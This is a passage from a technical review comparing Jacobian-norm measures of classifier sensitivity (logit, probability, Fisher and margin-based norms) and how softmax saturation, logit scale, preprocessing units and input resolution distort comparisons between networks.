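That is a defect in a penalty, but it can help when the norm is used only to predict generalization, as Novak and colleagues used it. They measured the norm at test points, where the probability norm includes information about the network's confidence. Confidence on unseen images is itself a clue to how well a network generalizes. So the logit norm could still be the better choice for a penalty, even if the probability norm predicts generalization better.

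In an appendix, Novak and colleagues derive how the probability Jacobian depends on confidence. If all logit gradients have about the same length, the norm of the correct class's row is roughly proportional to p_y(1 − p_y), where p_y is the predicted probability of that class. In terms of the loss L, this is e^(−L)(1 − e^(−L)). The norms they measured on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images followed this curve closely.

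However, the derivation expands ‖g_y − μ‖² as a sum of squares and wrongly drops the inner products of different logit gradients, which are zero only if those gradients are perpendicular. For two classes with opposite gradients, the true norm is √2 times the value given by both the upper and lower bounds. The dependence on p_y(1 − p_y) is still correct for two classes, so the error affects the constants more than the conclusion.

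Neither team centered the logits. Centering matters little for a penalty, because minimizing the raw norm also pushes the common part toward zero. It could matter a good deal for the result in Novak and colleagues' footnote, because their largest experiment varied the scale of the initial weights by a factor of 16. That could have given the networks very different common parts and made the raw logit norm a noisier predictor. Logits did better in Forouzesh and colleagues' comparison, though. Whether centered logits would beat probabilities in Novak and colleagues' setting is an open question.

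### Exact bounds on the softmax

When the logits change, the softmax probabilities change by at most half as much, measured by Euclidean length. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, notes that many papers assume a Lipschitz constant of 1 instead of 1/2, and that one claims 1/4. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) had already given 1/2 as an upper bound, and Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, calls the constant classical.

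The absolute values of the entries in row i of S sum to p_i(1 − p_i) + p_i Σ_{k≠i} p_k = 2p_i(1 − p_i), which is at most 1/2. The spectral norm of a symmetric matrix is at most its largest absolute row sum, so ‖S‖₂ ≤ 1/2.

Wang gives a more intuitive argument. For any vector v, vᵀSv is the variance of an entry of v drawn at random with probabilities p. If v has length one, this variance is at most 1/2, which it reaches when two entries are 1/√2 and −1/√2 and each has probability 1/2. With more than two classes, the softmax can only approach this value, because it never assigns a probability of exactly zero.

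Nair also tested the bound by randomly perturbing the inputs to softmax layers. The largest ratio of output change to input change was 0.4999, for attention scores in GPT-2. For a ResNet-50's logits on 25,000 images, the ratios stayed well below 1/2, but this is a weak test because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Even if every image's probability were split equally between two classes, the few random directions tested would almost never give a Euclidean ratio above 0.1.

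‖SJ‖₂ is therefore at most half the spectral norm of the centered logit Jacobian, and the same bound holds for the Frobenius norms. So if a network's centered logits are insensitive to the input, its probabilities are too, but the converse is false. The Fisher matrix satisfies ‖F‖₂ ≤ 2 max_k p_k(1 − p_k) ‖J‖₂². Zhang and colleagues omit the factor of 2 in their theorem, although they include it in their table of softmax norms. The theorem as printed fails for two classes with J equal to the identity, where ‖F‖₂ = 2p(1 − p).

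A different norm gives a different picture of which predictions are sensitive. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, asks how much probability can move in total if every logit changes by at most a small amount η. To first order, the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities is at most ηθ(p), where

θ(p) = 4 max_A p(A)(1 − p(A))

Here A is any set of classes and p(A) is its total probability. For a softmax with temperature τ, one divides by τ. The worst change raises every logit in A by η and lowers all the others by η, so θ depends on how evenly one can split the probability into two groups. θ reaches its maximum of 1 when an exactly even split is possible.

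For a uniform prediction over 1,000 classes, ‖S‖₂ is only 0.001, but θ is 1. Raising half the logits and lowering the other half moves as much total probability as in the two-class case, but each class's probability changes so little that the Euclidean length of the change is tiny. Finding the best split is hard in general when there are many classes. But when one class has at least half the probability, the best split is that class against all the others. For example, if the top class has probability 0.9, θ is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36.

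Emadi applied this to attention weights during the early training of three 774-million-parameter language models. The largest weight rose on average from 0.010 to 0.174, but the median θ stayed above 0.99 at every layer measured. So predictions can become much more concentrated without becoming less sensitive in this sense.

### The output layer of a language model

In a language model, the logits are W_U h, so the gradient of token i's logit with respect to the final hidden state h is just row i of W_U. This row is the token's output embedding, w_i. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, derive the squared Frobenius norm of the probability Jacobian with respect to h:

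Σ_i p_i² ‖w_i − w̄‖², where w̄ = Σ_k p_k w_k

This is the formula for probabilities in the table above, with embeddings in place of gradients. It requires no backward pass, but it measures sensitivity only to changes in the last hidden state. Measuring sensitivity to the input requires replacing each w_i with J_hᵀw_i, where J_h is the Jacobian of the hidden state with respect to the input.

Squaring the probabilities shrinks the norm when many tokens are plausible. If n tokens are equally likely and each embedding is at distance D from the mean, the norm is D/√n. With 100 such tokens, the prediction appears ten times less sensitive than it does under the Fisher norm, which weights by p_i instead of p_i² and stays at D.

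This effect seems to occur in practice. Liu and colleagues define a prediction's stability as a constant divided by the norm above. Across 309 varied prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, stability had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of candidate tokens, so less certain predictions tended to count as more stable.

Very confident predictions also count as stable, even when they are wrong. On one math problem, adding a clarification to the prompt reduced the norm almost sixfold, but accuracy fell from 100% to 0%.

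### Which output to use

Centered logits are a sensible default for comparing the functions that two classifiers with the same classes have learned, provided that the comparison accounts for differences in the overall scale of their logits. Their weakness is that they treat all pairs of classes equally. With 1,000 classes, only 999 of the 499,500 pairs (0.2%) involve the predicted class.

The margin, the top logit minus the second-highest, is more relevant to whether a small input change could flip the decision. Dividing the margin by the length of its gradient gives a simpler version of the CLEVER score that uses only the gradient at the input. A class with a lower logit than the runner-up may have a nearer decision boundary if its logit changes faster.

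Probabilities are the right output when a later calculation uses their values, as when a hospital multiplies a predicted risk by the cost of a missed diagnosis. A change from 0.990 to 0.991 then matters very little, so the Jacobian should be correspondingly small.

The loss gradient requires labels and measures how much a small change in the input could increase the loss on the correct answer. Using it as a penalty adds only one backward pass to ordinary training, but the gradient vanishes as the network fits its training data, which makes the penalty's weight harder to tune. In Varga and colleagues' experiments, this penalty performed better than the projected logit penalty on MNIST but worse on a 2,000-image subset of CIFAR-10.

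The Fisher norm is usually the best choice for language models and wherever the whole output distribution matters. It needs no labels, doesn't change when the same constant is added to every logit, and can be interpreted directly in terms of KL divergence. Evidence that it predicts robustness is still limited. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues' average of ‖F‖₂ ranked four image classifiers in the same order as CLEVER and a local Lipschitz estimate. One of their two attacks gave an order with the middle two models swapped.

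Their version for models without accessible gradients is much less reliable. It perturbs the input in random directions and takes the largest response, which almost always misses the most sensitive direction. For a ResNet-18 on medical images it gave 0.0056 instead of 5.95, and on CIFAR-100 it gave 0.0032 instead of 0.73. This shrank the difference between the two datasets from eightfold to less than twofold.

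## How softmax saturation and logit scale distort comparisons

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 10 changes none of its decisions, but it changes every Jacobian norm in the previous section. Take an input to a two-class network with a margin m of 1, and let the margin's gradient ∇m have length 1. If the margin is linear, it reaches zero at a distance of 1, which is where the decision boundary lies. Multiplying the logits by a constant multiplies the margin and its gradient alike, so the boundary stays where it is:

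| Logits multiplied by | Length of ∇m | Top probability | Probability gradient | Fisher norm | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 0.443 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.033 | 0.408 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.00045 | 0.067 | 1 |

The length of the probability gradient is p(1 − p)‖∇m‖. From the first row to the last, ‖∇m‖ grows tenfold, but softmax saturation shrinks p(1 − p) about 4,300-fold, because p(1 − p) falls roughly as e^(−m) at large margins. The rescaled network is therefore ten times as sensitive as the original when measured by its logits, but about 430 times less sensitive when measured by its probabilities. The Fisher norm also saturates, but at a larger logit scale.

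Near the boundary, a larger scale increases the probability gradient instead. At a margin of zero, p(1 − p) is 1/4 at any scale, so multiplying the logits by ten also multiplies the probability gradient by ten. At other inputs, the gradient rises with the scale until the top class has a probability of about 82%, and then falls. The probability goes from near 0 to near 1 as the input crosses the boundary, and a larger scale squeezes this change into a thinner band. Scaling up the logits can therefore lower the probability norm at most inputs and still raise its maximum.

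### A reversal between two models

Models that differ in more than scale can come out in the wrong order. Compare three two-class models at the same input, again with linear margins:

| Model | Margin | Length of ∇m | Distance to boundary | Probability gradient | Fisher norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.324 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0.0027 | 0.146 |
| C | 24 | 8 | 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00005 |

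Flipping B's decision takes half as large a change as flipping A's, but B's probability gradient is about 40 times smaller, so B looks much more robust. The Fisher norm also wrongly ranks B as more robust than A. The logit gradient ranks A and B correctly, but it makes C look eight times as sensitive as A, even though C's decision boundary is the farthest away.

### Longer training enlarges the logits

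This matters mainly because trained networks differ in logit scale. One reason they differ is the cross-entropy loss. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, doubling its logits lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it and training keeps enlarging the weights.

The simplest case has one weight w, one training example at x = 1, and a margin of wx. When the fit is good, the loss is close to e^(−w), and gradient descent with small steps follows dw/dt = e^(−w), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. This gives w ≈ log t. The margin's gradient with respect to x is w, so it grows as log t, while p(1 − p) falls as 1/t. Between t = 100 and t = 10,000, the decision boundary stays at x = 0, but the margin's gradient doubles from 4.6 to 9.2 and the probability gradient at the example falls 49-fold, from 0.045 to 0.0009.

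Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the same thing happens to any linear classifier if some linear classifier can get all the training data right. The weights follow

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. For almost all datasets the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, so the direction of w settles down while its length grows without limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, describes late training as increasing the norm while slowly rotating the direction.

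Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularization for 4,000 epochs. From epoch 400 to the end, the norm of the last layer's weights rose by 36% and the training loss fell about 67-fold, but the validation error fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%. When the training loss is this small, it roughly equals the average probability that the network gives to wrong classes. Probability gradients at the training images must therefore have shrunk greatly, even though the network made almost as many mistakes on validation images as before. The validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18 over the same period because the network gave higher probabilities to its remaining wrong predictions.

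For deep networks, the length of the weights can hide how much the logits have grown. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the outputs by c^L. This is true of a ReLU network with L layers and no biases. They prove that once the training loss is low enough, the weight norm grows as (log t)^(1/L), so the logits still grow in proportion to log t. With ten layers, an increase of 7% in every weight is enough to double the logits. (The proof for ReLU networks assumes infinitely small training steps.)

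Lyu and Li then sped up the process by raising the learning rate as the loss fell. On MNIST, the training loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ after 9,000 epochs, which requires margins above 1,800. Even 64-bit numbers cannot represent probabilities that small, so an ordinary softmax computation would give a probability Jacobian of exactly zero at the training images. The logit Jacobian J, by contrast, becomes very large. In a ReLU network without biases, the logits equal Jx, so a margin of 1,800 requires a margin gradient of length at least 1,800/‖x‖. The rising norm of the logit Jacobian would have suggested that the images were getting closer to the decision boundary, but their measured distance from it noticeably increased with longer training, on both training and test images.

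### Growth that logit scale does not explain

Khromov and Singh trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a small dataset of one-dimensional signals modeled on the digits, and tracked the largest spectral norm of the logit Jacobian over the training set. From initialization to convergence, this maximum grew 63-fold with 256 hidden units and 40-fold with 65,536.

They suggest that cross-entropy may be the cause, since it pushes the weights toward infinity. But the norm also grew under squared loss, where the targets are exactly 0 and 1 and larger logits therefore bring no benefit, and its values were only marginally lower than under cross-entropy. Even when a network's outputs stay between 0 and 1, they have to change steeply wherever examples of different classes lie close together, and the maximum over the training set measures the norm at those places.

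The pace of growth also suggests that more than logit scale was involved. In one run with 256 hidden units, the norm was 0.37 at initialization, 9.9 at epoch 10,000 and 19.4 at epoch 50,000. Growth proportional to log t would have added only about 20% over the last 40,000 epochs, but the norm nearly doubled. Either the function was still getting steeper for other reasons, or training had not yet reached the stage the theorems describe.

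A large Jacobian norm for the logits therefore reflects both the logits' scale and the function's shape, in proportions that vary between networks. Some common comparisons mix the two. For example, Khromov and Singh found much higher norms with the Adam optimizer than with plain stochastic gradient descent, and lower norms with stronger weight decay. The optimizer and weight decay also affect the size of the logits, so only a comparison that removes scale can show whether they change anything else.

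The same problem affects comparisons between ordinary networks and networks trained on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that adversarial training lowers the average top logit and the average gap between logits. The smaller scale by itself lowers the norm of the logit Jacobian, which exaggerates the gain in robustness. It also reduces softmax saturation, which can raise the norm of the probability Jacobian and hide the gain.

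### How the probability norm follows the loss

The previous section gave the approximate rule that Novak and colleagues derived for their own measure: the correct class's row of the probability Jacobian has a norm proportional to p_y(1 − p_y). That row is p_y(g_y − μ), and the difference expands to

g_y − μ = (1 − p_y)g_y − Σ_{j≠y} p_j g_j

Their equation 2 replaces the squared length of this sum with the sum of the squared lengths. If every logit gradient has the same squared length M, the squared norm of the row becomes

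M p_y² [(1 − p_y)² + Σ_{j≠y} p_j²]

The last sum is smallest when the other n − 1 classes share the remaining probability equally, and largest when one of them has all of it. The norm of the row is therefore √M p_y(1 − p_y) multiplied by a factor between √(n/(n−1)) and √2. For ten classes, these bounds are 1.05 and 1.41, so the way the other classes divide the remaining probability has little effect on the norm.

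The error from dropping the inner products (the cross terms) depends on the angles between the gradients. If every pair of gradients has the same cosine ρ, the correct squared norm is (1 − ρ) times the value from the formula above. A large component shared by all the logits can push ρ close to 1, and at ρ = 0.99 the formula overstates the norm tenfold. If the logits are centered first, the formula is only 5% too low for ten classes, under the same assumption. In either case, the curve keeps its shape as long as M and ρ don't vary much between inputs.

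The curve peaks at p_y = 1/2, where the cross-entropy loss is 0.69, and falls on both sides. A confident mistake therefore has as small a norm as a confident correct prediction, as in the two-class case.

Measurements by Novak and colleagues are consistent with this. They found misclassified test images whose Jacobian norms were many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, which also fits, since high norms occur where a network gives competing classes similar probabilities. Novak and colleagues suggest using the norm to estimate how much to trust a prediction. This would catch low-confidence errors but miss high-confidence ones, which are usually more dangerous.

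Their estimate for the full Jacobian, as opposed to the correct class's row, is inaccurate for these confident mistakes because it assumes that the incorrect classes share the remaining probability equally. If a network with ten classes instead gives 99.9% to a single wrong class, and the gradients are perpendicular and equal in length, the estimate is about 270 times too high.

Khromov and Singh found a correlation of only 0.03 between the loss and the norm of the logit Jacobian for a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, although misclassified images had high norms more often. We would expect such a weak correlation if the relation in Novak and colleagues' data comes mainly from the softmax. But the two studies used different architectures and norms, and a linear correlation can miss a relation that rises and then falls.

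### How much of the correlation could be confidence

Because the probability norm depends strongly on confidence, its correlation with generalization might have little to do with how steep the logits are. Suppose that two networks, X and Y, both have ‖∇m‖ = 1 everywhere. X gives its top class a probability of 50% on a tenth of the test images, Y does so on a fifth, and both give it 99.9% on the rest. If the 50% predictions are wrong half the time and the confident ones are always right, the error rates are 5% for X and 10% for Y. The average norms of the probability gradient are 0.026 and 0.051. They are nearly proportional to the error rates, although the logits of the two networks are equally sensitive.

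Novak and colleagues provide evidence against one version of this explanation. Among 2,160 networks that fit CIFAR-10 perfectly, training loss correlated poorly with generalization, and the best network had a training loss many orders of magnitude higher than some worse ones. Confidence on training images therefore cannot account for their result, though confidence on test images still could.

The same finding may explain why the logit norm predicted generalization less well in their experiments. A training loss of 10⁻² corresponds to a typical margin of about 5, and a loss of 10⁻⁸ to about 18. If the losses varied by many orders of magnitude, the logit scales varied several-fold, which would have directly affected the logit norms.

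They also found a similar, though noisier, relation between the norm and the loss at individual test images in networks trained with squared loss. This is only weak evidence that the relation reflects something beyond confidence, because a softmax can saturate regardless of the loss used in training.

Three tests would help to separate the two explanations:

1. Compute the average of p(1 − p) over the test images, with p the top class's probability. This takes only forward passes and no labels. If it predicts generalization as well as the Jacobian norm does, the Jacobian adds nothing.
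2. Compare networks with nearly the same average of p(1 − p), and see whether those with lower Jacobian norms still generalize better.
3. Divide each network's logits by a constant so that all the networks have the same average confidence, then recompute the norms. The decisions stay the same, so a correlation that survives cannot come from differences in average confidence.

Cacioli (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, ran the third kind of test on a different measure in predictive coding networks, where each layer adjusts its activity to reduce the errors in predictions between layers. The study compares two confidence scores by how well they separate correct predictions from mistakes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score from the softmax beat one from the network's internal prediction errors by 0.080. Dividing the logits by about 15 reduced the lead to 0.027,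 so about two thirds of the lead depended on logit scale. Cacioli added this test after seeing the main results, and it did not directly measure Jacobians. But it required no retraining, and it would be just as easy to apply to Jacobian norms.

Confidence could account for most of the correlation that Novak and colleagues found, but the published evidence doesn't establish its share.

### Defensive distillation

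In the mid-2010s, defensive distillation briefly seemed to be a successful defense against adversarial examples because of saturation. The method trains one network at a high softmax temperature, dividing its logits by a number such as 100, and then trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. The temperature is set back to 1 when the second network is used.

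The second network had learned to produce sensible probabilities after the division, so without the division the logits were far too large, and a margin of 5 became 500. The gradient of the loss is then proportional to e^(−500), which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point. Attacks that relied on this gradient failed, but later attacks succeeded by using the logits instead. Weng and colleagues cite this case to explain why CLEVER always works from logits.

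This is an example of gradient masking, which leaves nearby adversarial examples in place and only makes them harder to find by following the gradient. An effective defense instead moves the decision boundary farther from the data, as Gomes (2022) explains in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*.

Something similar can happen without any defense. Gomes attacked two ResNet-18 networks with ordinary training, one trained for 20 epochs and the other for 100. A one-step attack based on the loss gradient reduced accuracy to 3% for the first network and 43% for the second, while the strongest attack reduced both to 0%. Someone who used only the one-step attack would conclude that longer training had made the network more robust. Saturation may have contributed, but the one-step attack uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, which saturation doesn't change unless the entries round to zero.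 A more strongly curved loss surface is another possible cause.

Gomes proposes the average norm of the loss gradient as one measure of masking, and expects masked networks to have larger norms. In several of the masked networks Gomes tested, the loss rises sharply close to the data and then falls again, which makes an attack that takes one long step less effective. Defensive distillation, by contrast, masks gradients by making them vanish. The loss-gradient norm can therefore be unusually high or low in a network that is easy to fool, and it needs to be read alongside the results of a strong attack.

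### Matching temperatures

The most obvious way to correct for differences in scale is to divide each model's logits by its own temperature before computing the norms. For models A, B and C above, dividing B's logits by 4 and C's by 12 gives all three a margin of 2. The probability gradients become 0.105 for A, 0.210 for B and 0.070 for C. These are in the right order and inversely proportional to the distances.

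With many inputs, no single temperature can equalize all the margins, so the temperature depends heavily on which statistic one chooses to match. Cacioli trained otherwise identical networks with cross-entropy and with squared loss. Their accuracies were 78.5% and 79.0%, but the average length of the logit vector was 11.52 with cross-entropy and 0.78 with squared loss. Matching these lengths requires a temperature of about 15 for the cross-entropy network, while matching the average margins, 2.69 and 0.49, requires only about 5.5. At a temperature of 15, the cross-entropy network's average margin would be a little over a third of the other network's. Matching margins is safer because the length of the logit vector also includes the component shared by all the logits, which softmax ignores.

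Another option is to choose the temperature that minimizes the loss on held-out data, as is usual when calibrating a classifier. This makes the sensitivity measure depend on accuracy. An inaccurate model needs a high temperature to avoid overconfidence, and dividing by that temperature lowers its logit norm. In the extreme case of a network trained on random labels, the test predictions are no better than chance, so the best temperature is close to infinite. Dividing by it makes the network appear almost perfectly insensitive, even though it has memorized noise.

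A single temperature also cannot correct differences between inputs. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows two CIFAR-100 images for which a ResNet-56 had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.998. The network classified one correctly and ranked the correct class 27th for the other. Dividing all the logits by the same number makes both predictions less confident but keeps their margins in the same ratio.

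### Comparing at equal confidence

One can instead group the inputs by confidence and compare the models only within each group. With two classes, the logit, probability and Fisher measures at a given probability are all fixed multiples of ‖∇m‖, so they rank the models the same way.

Grouping inputs by confidence does not remove the effect of logit scale. Suppose a copy of a network has logits ten times larger. At a margin of 2, the original's inputs are at a distance of 2 from the boundary and its gradient has length 1, while the copy's inputs are at a distance of 0.2 and its gradient has length 10. The copy looks ten times as sensitive even though it makes the same decisions everywhere, so the temperatures have to be matched before the networks are compared.

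Grouping inputs by confidence also changes which inputs represent each model. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* reports that adversarially trained and standard networks are confident about different inputs, so a group with 95% confidence may contain easy images for one network and hard images for the other. Comparing only inputs on which both networks are about equally confident solves this, but may leave only a small, unusual part of the test set.

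The groups should be based on logit margins, because rounded probabilities hide large differences. In the example from Akhavan Attar and colleagues, the logarithm of Σ exp(z_k) was 32.5 for the correctly classified image and 14.1 for the other, although their top probabilities differed by only 0.002. (This quantity also includes the common part of the logits, so it is not itself a good basis for grouping.)

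### Dividing the margin by its gradient

If the temperature could be different for every input, one could set every margin to 1. The gradient's length would then be ‖∇m‖/m, which is the inverse of the first-order distance to the boundary:

distance ≈ m/‖∇m‖

The ratio does not change when the logits are multiplied by a constant or when the same function is added to all of them. It gives 2, 1 and 3 for models A, B and C. It takes one backward pass per rival class. With 1,000 classes, one would normally check only the few highest-scoring rivals, which risks missing a closer boundary.

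Lyu and Li's theory uses a related ratio, the margin divided by the L-th power of the weight norm. Computing it requires no Jacobian, and for fully connected ReLU networks it is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. The bound is usually loose, for the same reasons as the product of layer norms, and the ratio is hard to compare between networks of different depths.

The main weakness of m/‖∇m‖ is that it gives the exact distance to the decision boundary only when the margin is linear. For m(x) = tanh(5x) at x = 1, the margin is almost 1 and its slope is about 0.0009, so the ratio is about 1,100, but the actual distance is 1. The ratio cancels a constant scale factor, but it doesn't correct for saturation inside the network or a scale that varies with the input.

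Weng and colleagues take curvature into account. If the margin is γ, its gradient at the input has length b, and its matrix of second derivatives has a spectral norm of at most a in the surrounding region, then the distance to the boundary is at least

(−b + √(b² + 2aγ))/a

or the edge of the region, whichever is closer. With a margin and gradient of 1, the first-order distance is 1. The guaranteed distance is 0.73 if a = 1 and 0.36 if a = 10. The formula needs a smooth activation such as tanh, because the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere and the bending happens at the joins between linear pieces.

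In practice, *a* must be estimated by sampling points around the input, so the guarantee also becomes an estimate. On a seven-layer tanh network for CIFAR, this estimate was higher than the original CLEVER estimate for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24% when it was a random class. This is probably because the penalty for curvature grows with the square of the distance, and random classes usually have more distant boundaries. For the runner-up class, both methods gave averages of about 0.025, a quarter of the 0.101 that an actual attack needed.

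The ratio also measures something narrower than a Jacobian norm does, namely how close an input is to a change of decision. A model with large margins can therefore score well even if its outputs vary a great deal before the decision changes. A large distance is no advantage when the input is misclassified.

Moving the input along −∇m by the predicted distance and rerunning the network is an easy test of the linear approximation. If the class changes near that distance, the ratio is reliable in that direction. If it changes much earlier, the ratio is too high, and the distance at which it changed is an upper bound on the true distance to the decision boundary.

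## Input units, dimension and relative sensitivity

Each entry of J is a change in an output divided by a change in an input, so J has units of output per input. A network whose Jacobian norm is 255 when pixel values run from 0 to 1 has a norm of 1 when they run from 0 to 255. Dividing a margin by the norm of its gradient removes the scale of the logits, but the result is still a distance in input units.

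### Converting between units

Most image software standardizes the pixels before they enter the network, using x̃ = (x − m)/s, where m is the mean and s the standard deviation over the training set. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂x = (1/s) ∂f/∂x̃

Subtracting m has no effect on the derivative, but dividing by s does. Hoffman and colleagues divided MNIST pixels by 0.3081 (they call this the variance, but it is the standard deviation) and rescaled CIFAR-10 pixels to run from −1 to 1, which amounts to dividing by 0.5. They don't state the units of their Jacobian norms. If they measured the norms on preprocessed inputs, as their algorithm suggests, the norms for networks without regularization convert as follows:

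| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported norm | 32.9 | 115.1 | 3.5 |
| Divisor s | 0.3081 | 0.5 | |
| Norm per unit of raw pixel value | 107 | 230 | 2.2 |

More than a third of the apparent difference between the two networks therefore comes from preprocessing. Hoffman and colleagues also used the same penalty weight, 0.01, for both datasets, which in raw units penalizes the squared norm 2.6 times as heavily on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST. Preprocessing does not distort comparisons within one dataset, such as their finding that dropout lowered the norm on MNIST (to 21.5) and raised it on CIFAR-10 (to 184.2).

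Two models of the same data can also use different preprocessing. If model A takes pixels from 0 to 1 and has a norm of 10, while model B first divides those pixels by 0.25 and has a norm of 5, then B's norm per raw unit is 20. B is therefore twice as sensitive as A, although its norm before conversion is half as large.

Perturbation sizes have the same problem. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) allowed attacks to change each standardized pixel by up to 0.03 on both SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and CIFAR-10. But the pixel range was set to 2 units for SVHN and 4 for CIFAR-10, so the limit was twice as large relative to the range for SVHN.

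### Separate scales for separate inputs

If each input j has its own divisor s_j, converting to raw units divides column j of J by s_j. This can change the most sensitive direction as well as the norm, and it can reverse which of two models is more sensitive, even if both use the same preprocessing. Suppose two networks with two inputs and one output have gradients (1, 4) and (3, 0) on standardized inputs, and the divisors are 1 and 4. In standardized units, the first network is more sensitive, with a gradient norm of 4.12 against 3. In raw units, the gradients are (1, 1) and (3, 0), and the second network is more sensitive, with a norm of 3 against 1.41.

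The usual ImageNet divisors for the three color channels are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225, which are so close that a single divisor of 0.226 gives nearly the same result. In tabular data, however, the columns differ in meaning, scale and distribution, as Walker and colleagues point out. Standardized units are better for such data because a raw norm that adds the squared effect of one year of age to that of one dollar of income has no useful interpretation.

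The easiest way to get raw units is to make the preprocessing the first layer of the network and differentiate with respect to its input. This is also the only correct way when the software standardizes each image by its own mean and standard deviation. Then m and s depend on x, and differentiating them gives

∂x̃/∂x = (1/s)(I − 11ᵀ/d − x̃x̃ᵀ/d)

where 1 is the vector of all ones. The second term removes any response to a uniform change in brightness, and the third removes any response to a change in contrast. Per-image standardization is therefore part of the function. Dividing J by s would wrongly include sensitivity to both kinds of change.

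This usually matters little because it affects only two of the d directions. But in the ideal classifier that Walker and colleagues describe, every row of the Jacobian is a multiple of the input. If the input is a standardized image x̃, the third term cancels the whole Jacobian, and the sensitivity to the raw image is zero. The factor 1/s also varies between images, so an image with a fifth of the contrast has a gradient five times as long, other things being equal.

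### What resolution does to the gradient

Suppose we enlarge an image by copying each pixel k times, and the network averages the copies before doing anything else. Its decisions are the same as before. Each entry g_j of the gradient becomes k entries of g_j/k, so the gradient's length falls by a factor of √k:

√(Σ_j k (g_j/k)²) = ‖g‖/√k

The image's length rises by the same factor, √k. Going from 32 × 32 pixels to 224 × 224 makes k = 49, so the gradient becomes seven times shorter. The network becomes less sensitive to independent noise in each pixel, because averaging removes much of it, but its response to a change that affects all copies of a pixel equally stays the same.

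Networks don't necessarily average their inputs, though. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) study networks at initialization in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. For one neuron with d inputs, standard initialization gives each weight a variance of about 1/d, which keeps the size of the neuron's output independent of d. The gradient then has d entries of typical size 1/√d, so its length is about 1 at any resolution. But the absolute values of those entries sum to about d × 1/√d = √d, so an attacker who can change every pixel by up to ε can move the output by about ε√d. This worst-case response grows with resolution, even though the response to random noise stays the same.

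They prove that the mean squared derivative of a logit with respect to a pixel is also 1/d in deep ReLU networks, both fully connected and convolutional, whatever the architecture. The derivative is a sum over all active paths from the pixel to the logit, and each path contributes the product of its weights. When paths are longer or more numerous, these products are proportionally smaller, so the mean squared derivative doesn't change. Average pooling is an exception because its weights are fixed rather than random. Averaging over groups of *a* neurons shrinks the gradient's length by a factor of √*a*.

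To test this after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 × 256 by copying pixels. They trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size, spreading out the filters to cover similar parts of the image. Accuracy was the same at every size, but the sum of the absolute entries of the loss gradient on test images grew in proportion to √d. If the networks had averaged the copies, this sum would have stayed constant. On training images, the sum became independent of resolution late in training. Strong enough adversarial training also removed the growth on test images, but reduced accuracy.

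### The dispute over dimension

Galloway and colleagues replied that there is no inherent relationship between vulnerability and dimension. They enlarged MNIST images in the same spirit and trained small fully connected networks with and without batch normalization and weight decay. Their accuracies under an attack that changed each standardized pixel by up to 0.1 were:

| Image width | No weight decay | No weight decay, batch norm | Weight decay | Weight decay, batch norm |
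|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 66.7% | 22.9% | – | – |
| 56 | 53.2% | 8.6% | 87.9% | 66.2% |
| 84 | 47.6% | 6.1% | 87.9% | 65.1% |

In Galloway and colleagues' results, weight decay largely removes the effect of image size on accuracy under attack, even when batch normalization is present. They present batch normalization as a confounder in the earlier work, but without weight decay, accuracy falls as image size increases even in networks that don't use batch normalization. They tuned the strength of the weight decay separately for each image size, so a fixed setting might not work as well.

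The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that regularization weakens the effect and can remove it. Both sets of results fit the view that vulnerability tends to grow with resolution under ordinary training but doesn't have to.

Resizing by other methods also changes the information in an image. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) resized images from three datasets with bilinear interpolation and found that robustness generally fell as images grew, but for most attacks it was also worse when images were very small. Resolution can also change which model is most robust. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), the most robust model on one dataset, ResynthDB, was a MobileNet at widths of 64 and 128, an EfficientNet at 256, and a classifier built on CLIP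 at 400.

Comparing sensitivity across resolutions therefore requires specifying how the input changes. For independent noise of a fixed size per pixel, the Frobenius norm needs no correction. For a worst-case change of a fixed average size per pixel, the length of the change is proportional to √d, so one multiplies the spectral norm by √d. Applying this factor to Hoffman and colleagues' Frobenius norms, as a rough substitute for spectral norms, raises the CIFAR-10 to MNIST ratio from 2.2 to 4.3, because CIFAR-10 has 3,072 inputs and MNIST has 784.

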